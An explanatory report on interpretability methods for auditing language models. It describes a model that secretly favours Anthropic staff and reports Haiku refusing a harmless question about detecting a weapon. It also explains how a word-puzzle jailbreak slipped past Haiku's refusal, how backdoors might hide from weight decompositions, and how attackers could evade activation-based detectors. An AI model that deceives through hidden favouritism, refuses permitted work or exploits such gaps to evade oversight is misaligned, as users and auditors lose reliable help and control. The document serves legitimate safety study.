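The model that favours Anthropic's staff shows a more basic problem, which is that a tool may miss behaviour its prompts don't trigger. No internal tool helped the agent find the favouritism. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and one other tool all used activations recorded on the same 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts came from someone at Anthropic, nothing would have triggered the favouritism, and the activations may have contained no sign of it. The tool that got the model to write the user's side of the conversation exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The users it wrote kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, so the model itself supplied the input the auditor was missing, as with Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

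Finding a suitable prompt was unusually easy for the reward-model objective, because its feature was active at the start of almost every answer. A failure that depends on a rare combination of words is harder to find, because an activation-level tool does not indicate which inputs to try. Natural language autoencoders may also have a weakness with backdoors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put its own trigger into words, and they are unsure whether their method would detect one.

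Even with the right input, the auditor has to examine the right tokens. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so covering every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. In the tests for unspoken suspicion, the researchers therefore sampled 50 tokens from each answer. On one test, in which the model has the chance to blackmail an engineer, this sampling detected suspicion less often than reading the answers did, because the model voiced its suspicion in a short passage that the sample usually missed. A random sample of 50 tokens from a 5,000-token answer has about an 18 per cent chance of including any of a 20-token passage.

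Neither difficulty arose with the language-switching fault, because the researchers could tell from the faulty answers which conversations to examine and roughly where to look. Known jailbreaks offer the same advantage.

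## What internal analysis has explained about known jailbreaks

A researcher studying a known jailbreak starts with the prompt that causes the failure and the model's answer to it. Someone has already found that prompt, almost always by trying inputs on a running model.

### How people find jailbreaks now

Developers use red teams to attack their models before release, and many also pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Users find other jailbreaks and post them online. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has its own red team. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when one model refused, the team sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

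Some jailbreaks are universal, meaning one method works for many requests. AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of tests before launch. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

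Jailbreaking has become harder where developers have worked to prevent it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, the head of AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing and uses automated attackers to look for new ones, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

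### Building an attribution graph

The most detailed explanation of a single jailbreak comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the intermediate steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, sets out the method:

1. The researchers train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a long list of features, few of which are active at once. But it learns to reproduce what the feed-forward layers compute, not just to rebuild a set of activations. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
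2. They run the prompt through Haiku and copy its attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. Wherever the substitute's numbers differ from Haiku's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. Starting from the output token, software calculates how much each active feature contributed to that token and to other features. It then removes the features and connections that contributed little.
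4. The researchers label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

When the attention patterns are held fixed, the contributions to a feature's input add up. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a second feature would add 2 to the second feature's input.

A graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers therefore suppress or boost groups of features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

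### Why Haiku complied before it refused

Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that asks for instructions for making a weapon but gives the weapon's name only as a simple word puzzle, which Haiku has to solve. Haiku wrote the name and a sentence of general information about making the weapon, then refused to continue.

When a user asks the same question directly, Haiku refuses at once. In the graph for that refusal, features for the weapon combine with the word "make" to activate features for making it. These, together with features for a user-assistant conversation, activate a group of features that respond to harmful requests in general, which leads to the refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in open models also depends on a small part of the activations.

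The puzzle kept this chain from starting in time. Haiku produced the weapon's name piece by piece, with a separate process for each piece, and never combined the pieces into a representation of the weapon. The harmful-request features therefore had nothing to respond to until Haiku had written the name.

That does not explain why Haiku carried on after writing the name. According to the graphs, it produced the next few words mainly by copying and following grammar. Two features related to harmful requests or refusal were active on the name, but only at about 30 and 10 per cent of their peak levels on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Haiku had represented the weapon and the request for instructions separately, and that its attention heads had failed to combine them.

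To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon just after Haiku wrote the weapon's name, at ten times the strength it reached later in the answer. The harmful-request features became active, and Haiku could then refuse immediately. Boosting features that respond more generally to the weapon's name raised the chance of an immediate refusal to no more than 6 per cent. Haiku had therefore been missing the combination of weapon and request.

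Haiku supplied the combination itself by restating the request in its answer. The features for making the weapon then rose to about 80 per cent of their level on the direct request, but Haiku was already in the middle of a sentence, and the chance of an outright refusal at that point was only about 5 per cent. Once it had started on specifics, grammar and consistency kept it going to the end of the sentence or clause. At the start of the next sentence, the harmful-request features combined with features that mark a new sentence, and Haiku refused.

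The researchers used this explanation to predict how changing the prompt could delay the refusal, and the changed prompt was somewhat more effective. So the explanation helped them make a prediction, but only about a variation of a jailbreak they already had. Even small changes to the prompt can change the result. Replacing one harmless word in the puzzle with another made Haiku very likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request.

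### What the graphs left out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers believe even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The jailbreak shows two of the gaps. A graph consists of active features, so it cannot show why the refusal features were barely active after Haiku wrote the weapon's name. The researchers had to look up those features separately and guess why. Graphs also copy attention patterns without explaining them. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and kept the attention patterns fixed, Haiku still refused, but mostly without the "However" that had introduced its refusal. When they let the attention patterns change, Haiku kept complying. So an important part of the mechanism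 that stopped the answer runs through attention, which the graph does not trace.

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied the same method to a simpler version of the puzzle, which Haiku refuses. They had expected the simpler version to behave like a mix of the direct request and the successful jailbreak. But the features for making the weapon were missing from the graph, and the word "make" seemed to have little influence on the refusal. So they kept the simpler puzzle but changed the question to a harmless one, about how to detect the weapon, and Haiku still refused. Haiku answers that question when the user asks it plainly or disguises the weapon's name with the puzzle from the successful jailbreak.

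Here a graph led researchers to a fault that nobody had suspected, although it was an unnecessary refusal and not a jailbreak. They confirmed it by ordinary prompting but could not find its cause, because the paths leading into the harmful-request features came mostly from error nodes, which have no interpretation. Haiku may have refused because the spelling resembled jailbreaks it had learned to refuse in training, but the researchers found no direct evidence of this.

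Chen and Lindsey also found some of the published feature descriptions misleading. One feature appeared from its sample texts to be about making the weapon, but it responded just as strongly to usernames containing the weapon's name and to an emoji. The collection of sample texts was too narrow to reveal this. An auditor who relied on such descriptions could misread a graph even if every connection in it were correct.

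The method also needs a lot of computer memory. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares graphs for harmless prompts, failed attacks and successful attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, a much older open model. Its main analysis covers only the first six of the model's 32 layers because memory was limited.

Lindsey and colleagues think their present method would very likely miss the computation that matters in a safety audit, so a search that finds no problem should reduce an auditor's suspicion only slightly.

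### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, explaining a few would help greatly in predicting the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, producing 10,800 attempts, and had another language model judge which succeeded. Four different methods ranked first across the five models. The best method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on Ministral but only 14 per cent on the smallest Llama model.

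The team then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the training data included every attack method, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on three models and at least 70 per cent on the other two, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

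When the team left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, accuracy fell sharply and was often worse than guessing. On four of the five models, the probes' average accuracy on the omitted methods was between 41 and 64 per cent, depending on the model and the type of probe. On Ministral, which had no dedicated safety training, the averages were between 74 and 79 per cent.

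Shifting the models' activations in the direction that one type of probe associated with failed attacks cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0 to 4.8 per cent on average, so the probes had found something that affects behaviour. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but add that a shared mechanism may exist in a form too complicated for their probes to detect.

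*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) examines one such mechanism more closely, using a single family of attacks. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-chat with jailbreaks produced by an improved version of GCG, the gradient-guided search that contestants used to look for planted triggers. They divided the model into about 1.6 million connections between its parts. Using 100 successful jailbreaks, they found that a circuit of about 5 per cent of those connections could reproduce the start of the compliant answers.

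To test the circuit's role, the researchers removed it while the model chose the first token of its answer, then let the intact model continue. On 50 test jailbreaks covering a range of harmful requests, the model refused 80 per cent of the time. But it also refused 30 per cent of the time when the researchers instead put a random token at the start of the answer. On a second set of jailbreaks, about hacking and theft, the figures were 48 and 28 per cent. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the first token in any way, rather than from removing this circuit in particular.

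Mehrbod and colleagues did not check whether removing the circuit harms the model's performance on ordinary tasks. When they removed it for the whole answer, the model wrote nonsense, so the circuit evidently does more than respond to jailbreaks. The circuit has about 80,000 connections, far too many for a person to read as an explanation. The search began with 100 working jailbreaks, so an auditor would need a collection of attacks before using the method.

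### Recognizing attacks of an unfamiliar kind

Detecting attacks on a model generalizes better to new attack methods than predicting whether an attack will work. Developers already use detectors that read activations. OpenAI added some to GPT-5.6 to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

*MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detector on 40 types of attack, five in each of eight categories, and on five open models with 3 to 20 billion weights. Besides jailbreaks, the categories include malicious instructions hidden in documents, poisoned databases and planted backdoors. For each combination of attack and model, the team paired 500 attacked runs with clean runs of the same tasks, which gave 100,000 pairs.

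The detector records every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. It compresses them into a profile that runs from the first layer to the last, and compares this with profiles of harmless prompts on the same model. A classifier trained on known attacks then evaluates the profile, while a second test measures how unusual the profile is without reference to any attack. Either test can raise an alarm, and each is allowed up to half of the permitted false alarms.

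To see how well the detector would cope with new attacks, the team left attack types, or whole categories, out of its training.

| What the team held back | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The attack type | 81.1% | 0.70% |
| The whole category of attacks | 78.1% | 0.66% |
| The whole category, and calibration for the model | 5.0% | 0.69% |

Leaving out a whole category of attacks made little difference, so attacks of very different kinds disturb the activations in partly similar ways. The last row shows how much the detector depends on a baseline of the model's normal activity. It still ranked attacks above harmless prompts fairly well on a new model, but the alarm threshold taken from another model was wrong for the new one.

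A much simpler detector, which looked only at short sequences in the prompt's text, caught 92.7 per cent of attacks of unseen types. On average, reading the activations was no better than reading the prompt. But the text detector missed every attack of at least one type, while MechAudit caught at least half of the attacks of every type. Guo and colleagues reasonably put more weight on the worst case than on the average, because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

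Most alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. If one request in a thousand were an attack, a million requests would produce about 810 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the detector, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how it works may be able to evade it. All 40 attack types come from published research, and a new type could differ from them more than they differ from one another.

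### Why recognition does not give prediction

MechAudit's alarms do not show whether an attack will succeed. Success rates in the study ranged from 18.3 per cent on the most resistant model to 48.7 per cent on the least resistant. Guo and colleagues tried to separate successful attacks from failed ones using the activations, and scored 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Catching 95 per cent of the successful attacks would have meant flagging about 90 per cent of the failed ones.

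This seems to conflict with the 70 to 80 per cent accuracy of the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained, but those probes probably benefited from a shortcut. When Guo and colleagues pooled all their attacks and models, their score rose to 0.656, because some combinations of attack and model succeed more often than others and a classifier can learn to recognize them. The earlier probes could have done the same, since their training and test data contained the same attack methods. A probe that merely recognized a method with a 90 per cent success rate would often predict the outcome correctly, but it would have no basis for predicting the outcome of a method it had never seen.

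Like any activation-level tool, a detector needs somebody to supply the prompts. An auditor could automate the search by generating prompts and keeping those that the detector scores highly. But a search guided by MechAudit would collect prompts that look like attacks, with almost no indication of which ones work. A search guided by probes that predict whether a jailbreak will succeed would probably find variations of the jailbreaks in their training data.

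Lindsey and colleagues came closer to reading the refusal mechanism from the weights. With their substitute model, they could estimate how strongly its features influence one another across prompts in general, as well as graph single prompts. They traced these general influences back from a harmful-request feature to features for particular kinds of harm, such as weaknesses deliberately built into software, and forward to features that produce refusals. They also used graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts to identify several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused.

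The features for particular harms respond mostly to ordinary text, the kind a model is trained on first, while the harmful-request features respond mostly to conversations with an assistant. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about many separate harms from ordinary text, and that later training connected those harms to a general tendency to refuse.

Such a map shows which ideas lead to a refusal once they are active. To predict jailbreaks from it, an auditor would also have to know which wordings of a dangerous request fail to activate those ideas. That depends largely on how attention combines the words of a prompt, and the substitute model does not compute attention itself. It reuses the attention patterns from a run of the real model on a prompt that somebody has already chosen.

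Haiku's weights were the same when it complied in one sentence and refused in the next, so the weapon jailbreak would not have shown up as damage to the refusal mechanism either. An auditor who had inspected the connections from harmful requests to refusal beforehand would have found them working.

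## Splitting a model's weights into working parts

The attribution graphs of Haiku describe a substitute for its feed-forward layers, so researchers had to check each finding against Haiku itself. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into many small parts that add up to the originals. Ideally, each part does one recognizable job, and the model needs only a few parts for any one input. An auditor could then look through the parts for one with no legitimate use, without having to guess which input activates it.

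In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart an entire small language model in this way. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and the team trained it on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. Half of the team work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

### Rank-one matrices and a leftover

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers *u* multiplied by a row of numbers *v*. The row determines what the part reads, because the part responds to an input *x* only as far as *x* points in the direction of *v*. The column determines what it then writes. A weight matrix *W* is the sum of such parts and a leftover, Δ:

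*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + Δ

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and four weights. One way to split its matrix leaves nothing over:

```
| 3  1 |     | 2  2 |     |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  | -1   1 |
```

The first part is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1), and the second is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (4, 4), all of which comes from the first part. For the input (1, −1), the layer outputs (2, −2), all of which comes from the second part. If the layer only ever receives multiples of these two inputs, then for each input one of the parts can be deleted without changing the output.

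The same matrix can be split in many other ways. For example, its left and right columns, each padded with zeros, are also rank-one matrices that add up to it, but then computing the output for either input requires both parts. The first split is better only because of the inputs the layer receives.

Bushnaq and colleagues allow a matrix to be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, so that the parts can represent mechanisms in superposition.

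### Causal importance and the five loss terms

A second network, trained together with the parts, estimates how much each part matters at each token. This estimate, the part's causal importance *g*, lies between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, removing any of the part should change the model's output. If *g* is 0, removing some or all of the part should not change the output. The leftover has an importance of 0 by definition. The importance network's published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study.

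Training tests these estimates by scaling each part down and comparing the model's predictions with the original ones. The scale is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 therefore always stays whole. A part with an importance of 0.6 can lose up to 40 per cent of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can disappear altogether.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms.

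| Loss term | When it is high |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Predictions change when *r* is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Predictions change when an optimizer picks the most damaging values of *r* |
| Importance minimality | Many parts matter at the same token |
| Frequency minimality | The same part matters at many tokens |
| Leftover size | The parts do not add up to the original matrices |

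The frequency term grows slightly faster than frequency itself, so the penalty for one part that matters half the time is larger than the combined penalty for two parts that each matter a quarter of the time. This makes training more likely to separate two unrelated jobs that happen to fit in a single rank-one matrix.

The adversarial term is the main advance on the team's earlier method. A simpler test would remove all the supposedly unimportant parts at once, but two parts can cancel each other out. If one raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both has no effect, even though each matters on its own. A fake set of parts could also pass the simpler test. Someone could invent a separate part for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text, and declare it unimportant for every other text. With the other parts removed, the remaining one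 would reproduce the output perfectly but contain no information about how the model works. The fake fails when some of the other invented parts are left on.

Random values of *r* reveal some of these problems but seldom include the worst combinations. The optimizer searches for those combinations by adjusting *r* in small steps that each make the predictions worse. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial term, such a search could make its predictions worse than random.

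### Ten thousand parts in use

The team split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts but left out the embedding table, which also serves as this model's output matrix. The decomposition therefore doesn't cover the table where auditors have had the most success finding faults by inspection. By the end of training, 9,972 parts had an average importance above one in a million, and the team counts these as in use. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1 per cent, had an importance above zero at any position in the text.

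The number of parts in use seems to depend more on the model than on the settings. When the team repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many parts available, it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, counted in a slightly different way. By contrast, transcoders like the one built for Haiku used nearly every additional feature they were given.

The parts are less stable. The team reran the decomposition from different random starting points and looked for the closest match to each part. The average similarity was 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct set of parts exists. Two auditors using the same method on the same model could therefore get rather different lists of parts.

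Many of the parts have recognizable functions. In the second layer, one attention part responds to forms of "to be", and another responds to words that often come before them, such as "there" and "it". Most attention parts are spread over several heads, so someone studying one head at a time would see only a fraction of each.

### A princess and a bracket

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find out why, the team searched for the parts needed for this prediction and traced the connections between them in an attribution graph. The two strongest routes were easy to interpret. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other responds to the verb and makes an object pronoun more likely. When the team removed a single part on the first route, the model's top prediction changed to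 "his".

Six parts, almost all from these two routes, are enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full model. However, when the optimizer chose which other parts to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts produce the right word but do not suppress the routes that lead to other words. A search that accounted for this interference kept 150 parts, and even then the optimizer could lower the probability to 0.443.

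In the second case, the model is given "< u , v" and predicts the closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. The search kept 158 parts. Removing the two that contributed most lowered the probability to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions towards other symbols such as ")". The model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer identified which kind.

Both cases began with a prompt and a correct answer. The six-part explanation of "her" could also mislead auditors, because it looks complete and works on the original prompt but leaves out parts that could produce a wrong answer. Bushnaq and colleagues believe much of the earlier research that looked for circuits without adversarial tests has the same problem.

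### How much of the model the parts explain

A language model's performance is usually measured by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The original model's loss is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7 per cent for the correct token. With all the parts but no leftover, the loss is 2.72. With only the parts whose importance is above zero at each token, it is 2.94, a typical probability of 5.3 per cent.

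These differences are more significant than they look, because most of a model's improvement comes early in training. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, and 2.72 after about 82 per cent. The roughly 205 parts that matter at a typical position therefore reproduce a noticeably weaker model. The leftover, which is supposed to do nothing, also makes a measurable difference.

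The adversarial results are much worse. The team measured the divergence between the original model's predictions and the ablated model's, where 0 means identical predictions. The optimizer could scale down only the leftover and parts with an importance below 1, and it had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch.

| Optimizer steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
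| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the ablated model typically gives about 2.3 times less probability to the tokens that the original would choose. At 25.3, it gives them about 90 billion times less. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of no more than 10.8. Removing the right combination of parts that the method marks as unimportant can therefore destroy the model's predictions.

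Bushnaq and colleagues would like the method to be more robust, but not perfectly robust. In superposition, every idle mechanism adds a little noise, which normally averages out. An optimizer could remove only the mechanisms whose noise is negative, which would change the output even if the decomposition were correct. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough. The team suggests that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to make in practice.

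That standard is reasonable for editing a model but too weak for ruling out failures. A claim that no part of a model helps with some harmful task holds only if the parts labelled unimportant are harmless in every combination an input could produce. A divergence of 25.3 doesn't show that any input can produce a harmful combination, because the optimizer changed the weights directly, while someone attacking a chatbot can only change the prompt.

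### Editing one part by hand

If a part's job is clear, rewriting the part should have a predictable effect. To test this, the researchers tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so a rule about colons would not work, and the researchers instead chose a part in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to the same character elsewhere. They kept the row that determines what the part responds to and replaced the column that determines its output with one that strongly favours the token "o".

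The edit worked, but small adapters trained in the ordinary way on 947 examples of the desired behaviour disturbed the model's other predictions less. Adapters trained on only ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the edit did, but disturbed unrelated text more. The team also acknowledges choosing emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted only to them. Still, the team planned a change to the weights from its understanding of one part, and the change had roughly the expected effect. An auditor who had found a harmful part could try to disable it in the same way.

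### Mechanisms that the data never use

Finding the harmful part is harder because the importance estimates are learned from text. The decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens. If the model had a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of them, the backdoor's mechanism might get its own part or might end up in the leftover. Bushnaq and colleagues do not test this, so this is an inference from their loss terms.

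Four of the five terms depend on the text. If a mechanism has no effect on any text used for the decomposition, those four terms are the same however its weights are divided up. The fifth term, the size of the leftover, does not depend on the text, so it still pushes training to include the mechanism's weights somewhere among the parts. A large mechanism is therefore unlikely to remain in the leftover, but none of the terms favors keeping it in one part.

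The two-by-two matrix illustrates this. Suppose that its two inputs are always equal in the text used for the decomposition, and an attacker's trigger is (1, −1). This split would then do just as well as the earlier one on all five terms:

```
| 3  1 |     | 3  1 |     |  0  0 |
| 1  3 |  =  | 3  1 |  +  | -2  2 |
```

For (1, 1), the first part gives the correct output of (4, 4), and the second contributes nothing at any strength. There is no leftover. But for the trigger, the first part outputs (2, 2) and the second (0, −4), which add up to the layer's true response of (2, −2). In the earlier split, one part produced this whole response. Here, the explanation is divided equally between a part that looks ordinary and one that looks unused, and an auditor couldn't learn what the trigger does from either alone. Training might arrive at the more useful split by luck, depending on where it starts.

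Some of the mechanism could also stay in the leftover. The penalty adds up squared differences, so leaving out a mechanism made of small changes to many weights adds less to the penalty than leaving out one made of a few large changes. The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 would not reveal the missing part either, because the loss is averaged over text without the trigger.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the earlier version of the method to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active parts. Suppressing the parts linked to one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on other facts. But these 96 parts can represent hardly any of GPT-2's other abilities. Christensen and Smith note that how much of a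 model the method can explain depends on the amount of data.

They also warn about using too little data. If most parts are idle, training can use them to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the right answers but does not exist in the original model. An auditor who searched the unused parts for a hidden mechanism might therefore find one that the method had invented. To make such circuits harder to build, they tested the decomposition on random subsets of layers, so that a new circuit could not rely on all of its pieces being present.

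A developer with the training data is in a better position, because the text used for the decomposition would include any poisoned documents. The mechanism could still be easy to overlook. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the 250 poisoned documents made up 1.6 of every million training tokens for the largest model. If a part mattered at every token of those documents and nowhere else, its average importance would be just above the cut-off of one in a million. If it mattered only for the several hundred random tokens in each document, its average importance would fall below the cut-off and the part would count as unused. An auditor could lower the cut-off, but the team found that parts often have very small activations that mean nothing.

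Jailbreaks present a different difficulty because they can come from combinations of parts that look harmless individually. The weapon jailbreak worked on Haiku largely through a combination of copying, grammar and the habit of finishing a sentence, which ordinary text uses all the time. A decomposition would probably include the parts for all of these, and none would look suspicious. With 9,972 parts, there are nearly 50 million pairs, and the princess example alone involved about 150 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained how the parts interact at the model's nonlinear units, which an auditor would need to know to predict what a new combination would do.

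### Larger models, one matrix at a time

A model of 67 million weights is tiny by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) presents a method that works on matrices from much larger models. The method learns a list of activation features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and ties each rank-one part to one feature, so the part is active only when the feature is. Training compares the output of the active parts with the output of the matrix. The earlier method has to compare the model's final predictions, which in a deep model are many layers away from the matrix.

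The researchers applied both methods to one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To test whether each part had a coherent function, they showed a language model four texts on which the part was active and one from another part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Model | New method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
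|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

The researchers ran these tests of an older, competing method themselves, and its developers say it usually needs extensive tuning for each new model. But it stayed near chance on the two larger models even when the researchers ignored weak activations, which should have helped it.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They looked for a well-studied circuit that helps the model choose the right name in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. The decomposition contained parts for known steps of this circuit, such as detecting that a name has occurred before. When the researchers removed one pair of parts from the weights, the attention pattern they expected to disappear mostly disappeared. But they already knew from earlier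 work which steps to look for.

For an audit, the new method makes the problem of missing data worse. Its loss has no term that requires the parts to add up to the matrix. The parts only have to reproduce the matrix's output on the training text, so the decomposition can omit any mechanism that this text never activates. The method also drops the adversarial tests because they had mixed or harmful effects on the results. Cao and colleagues openly accept the dependence on data because, in their view, the weights alone do not determine which of the many possible splits corresponds to mechanisms the model uses.

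### Models trained to be readable

OpenAI's researchers avoided the choice between splits by training models whose individual weights are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

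The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they used software to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

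The researchers found a failure by studying a second circuit, which helps the model decide whether to end a list with one square bracket or two. The right choice depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model did make this mistake on longer lists. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment also made the model close an unnested list with two brackets.

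This is much closer to what an audit needs than the other results on trained language models. The researchers worked out which class of inputs the model should fail on and why, then confirmed that it failed on them. But they started from a task they had chosen, and they picked the three circuits they studied by hand because those looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day.

Sparse models may also make unused mechanisms easier to notice. Four central components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The purposes of the other 32 are unknown, but an auditor can at least see and count them in the weights, whatever text the model has processed. The team hopes that people will eventually be able to trace circuits like this without data for a particular task. They would first have to know what each node represents,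 and some nodes that look simple on one task respond to other things in the wider training text.

At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights are easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both interpretability and prediction, but the researchers have not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many weights. The researchers describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models.

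There are two possible ways to apply this work to ordinary models. OpenAI's researchers report early results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate between their activations at each layer. An auditor using this method would again be reading a substitute for the original model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* suggests explaining the weights of ordinary models one by one, but only after someone has found a way to rewrite those weights in an interpretable form, which parameter decomposition attempts to provide.

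## Labelling every neuron or feature

Parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training are both motivated by the belief that an ordinary model's neurons are too tangled to read one at a time. Nick Cammarata, whose earlier research on image networks helped establish this belief, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it is mistaken. He thinks most neurons have one main function that a person can recognize, so researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a second network to untangle it. If he is right, people or AI agents could label every neuron in a model, but an auditor would still want to know whether the labels reveal the model's failures.

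### A cat, a car and a V shape

The best-known confusing neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The introductory post *what are polysemantic neurons*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual argument that these meanings are unrelated. If the neuron detected something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, ferrets and snakes should also activate it. According to the post, researchers who ran tests like this found that only cats and cars did.

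When Cammarata looked at the images again, he saw a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. This is better evidence than the label alone, because flames and foxes are neither cats nor cars. The neuron still detects cats and cars, as Cammarata clarified in a 30 October revision, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

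Cammarata explains most such mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that first responds to one thing comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. In another case, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron in a frontier language model responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses also contained "pr" words.

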